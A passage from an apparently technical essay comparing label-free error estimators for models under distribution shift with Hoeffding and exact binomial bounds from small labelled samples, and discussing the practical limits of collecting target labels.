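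The 98.9% for the critic's bounds is a frequency over a particular set of benchmarks. It would be the probability of success on a new target only if that target resembled a random draw from the same set. The δ in the theorem doesn't include the chance that the theorem's assumption fails.

Applying Hoeffding's inequality to a random sample of labelled target inputs avoids this problem. At 99% confidence, its margin equals the average distance of the critic-based bounds at surprisingly small sample sizes:

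| Method without target labels | Average distance from true error | Random target labels with the same margin |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement discrepancy, features | 28.4 points | 29 |
| Disagreement discrepancy, logits | 15.3 points | 99 |
| ODD, logits | 11.9 points | 163 |

The estimators compare even less favourably with labelling a small random sample. If 37 randomly chosen target examples are labelled, the model's error rate on them is within 6.6 percentage points of its true target error rate on average, even in the worst case, where the model is wrong half the time. This matches the accuracy of average thresholded confidence, the most accurate estimator in the table.

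Hoeffding's inequality is also quite loose when errors are rare. For a model that makes 5 errors on 100 labelled target examples, it gives an upper bound of 17.2% on the error rate at 95% confidence. The exact binomial calculation, which Bazinet and colleagues use for their disagreement rates, gives 10.2%, the highest error rate at which the model would still have a 5% chance of making 5 or fewer errors.

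Collecting even a hundred labels may not be feasible. Someone with hundreds of target populations would need a separate sample from each. A radiologist can label an old X-ray in minutes, but checking a prediction about the next five years means waiting five years. In the Boston example, All of Us doesn't record in-hospital deaths, so no test set could be built from its data.
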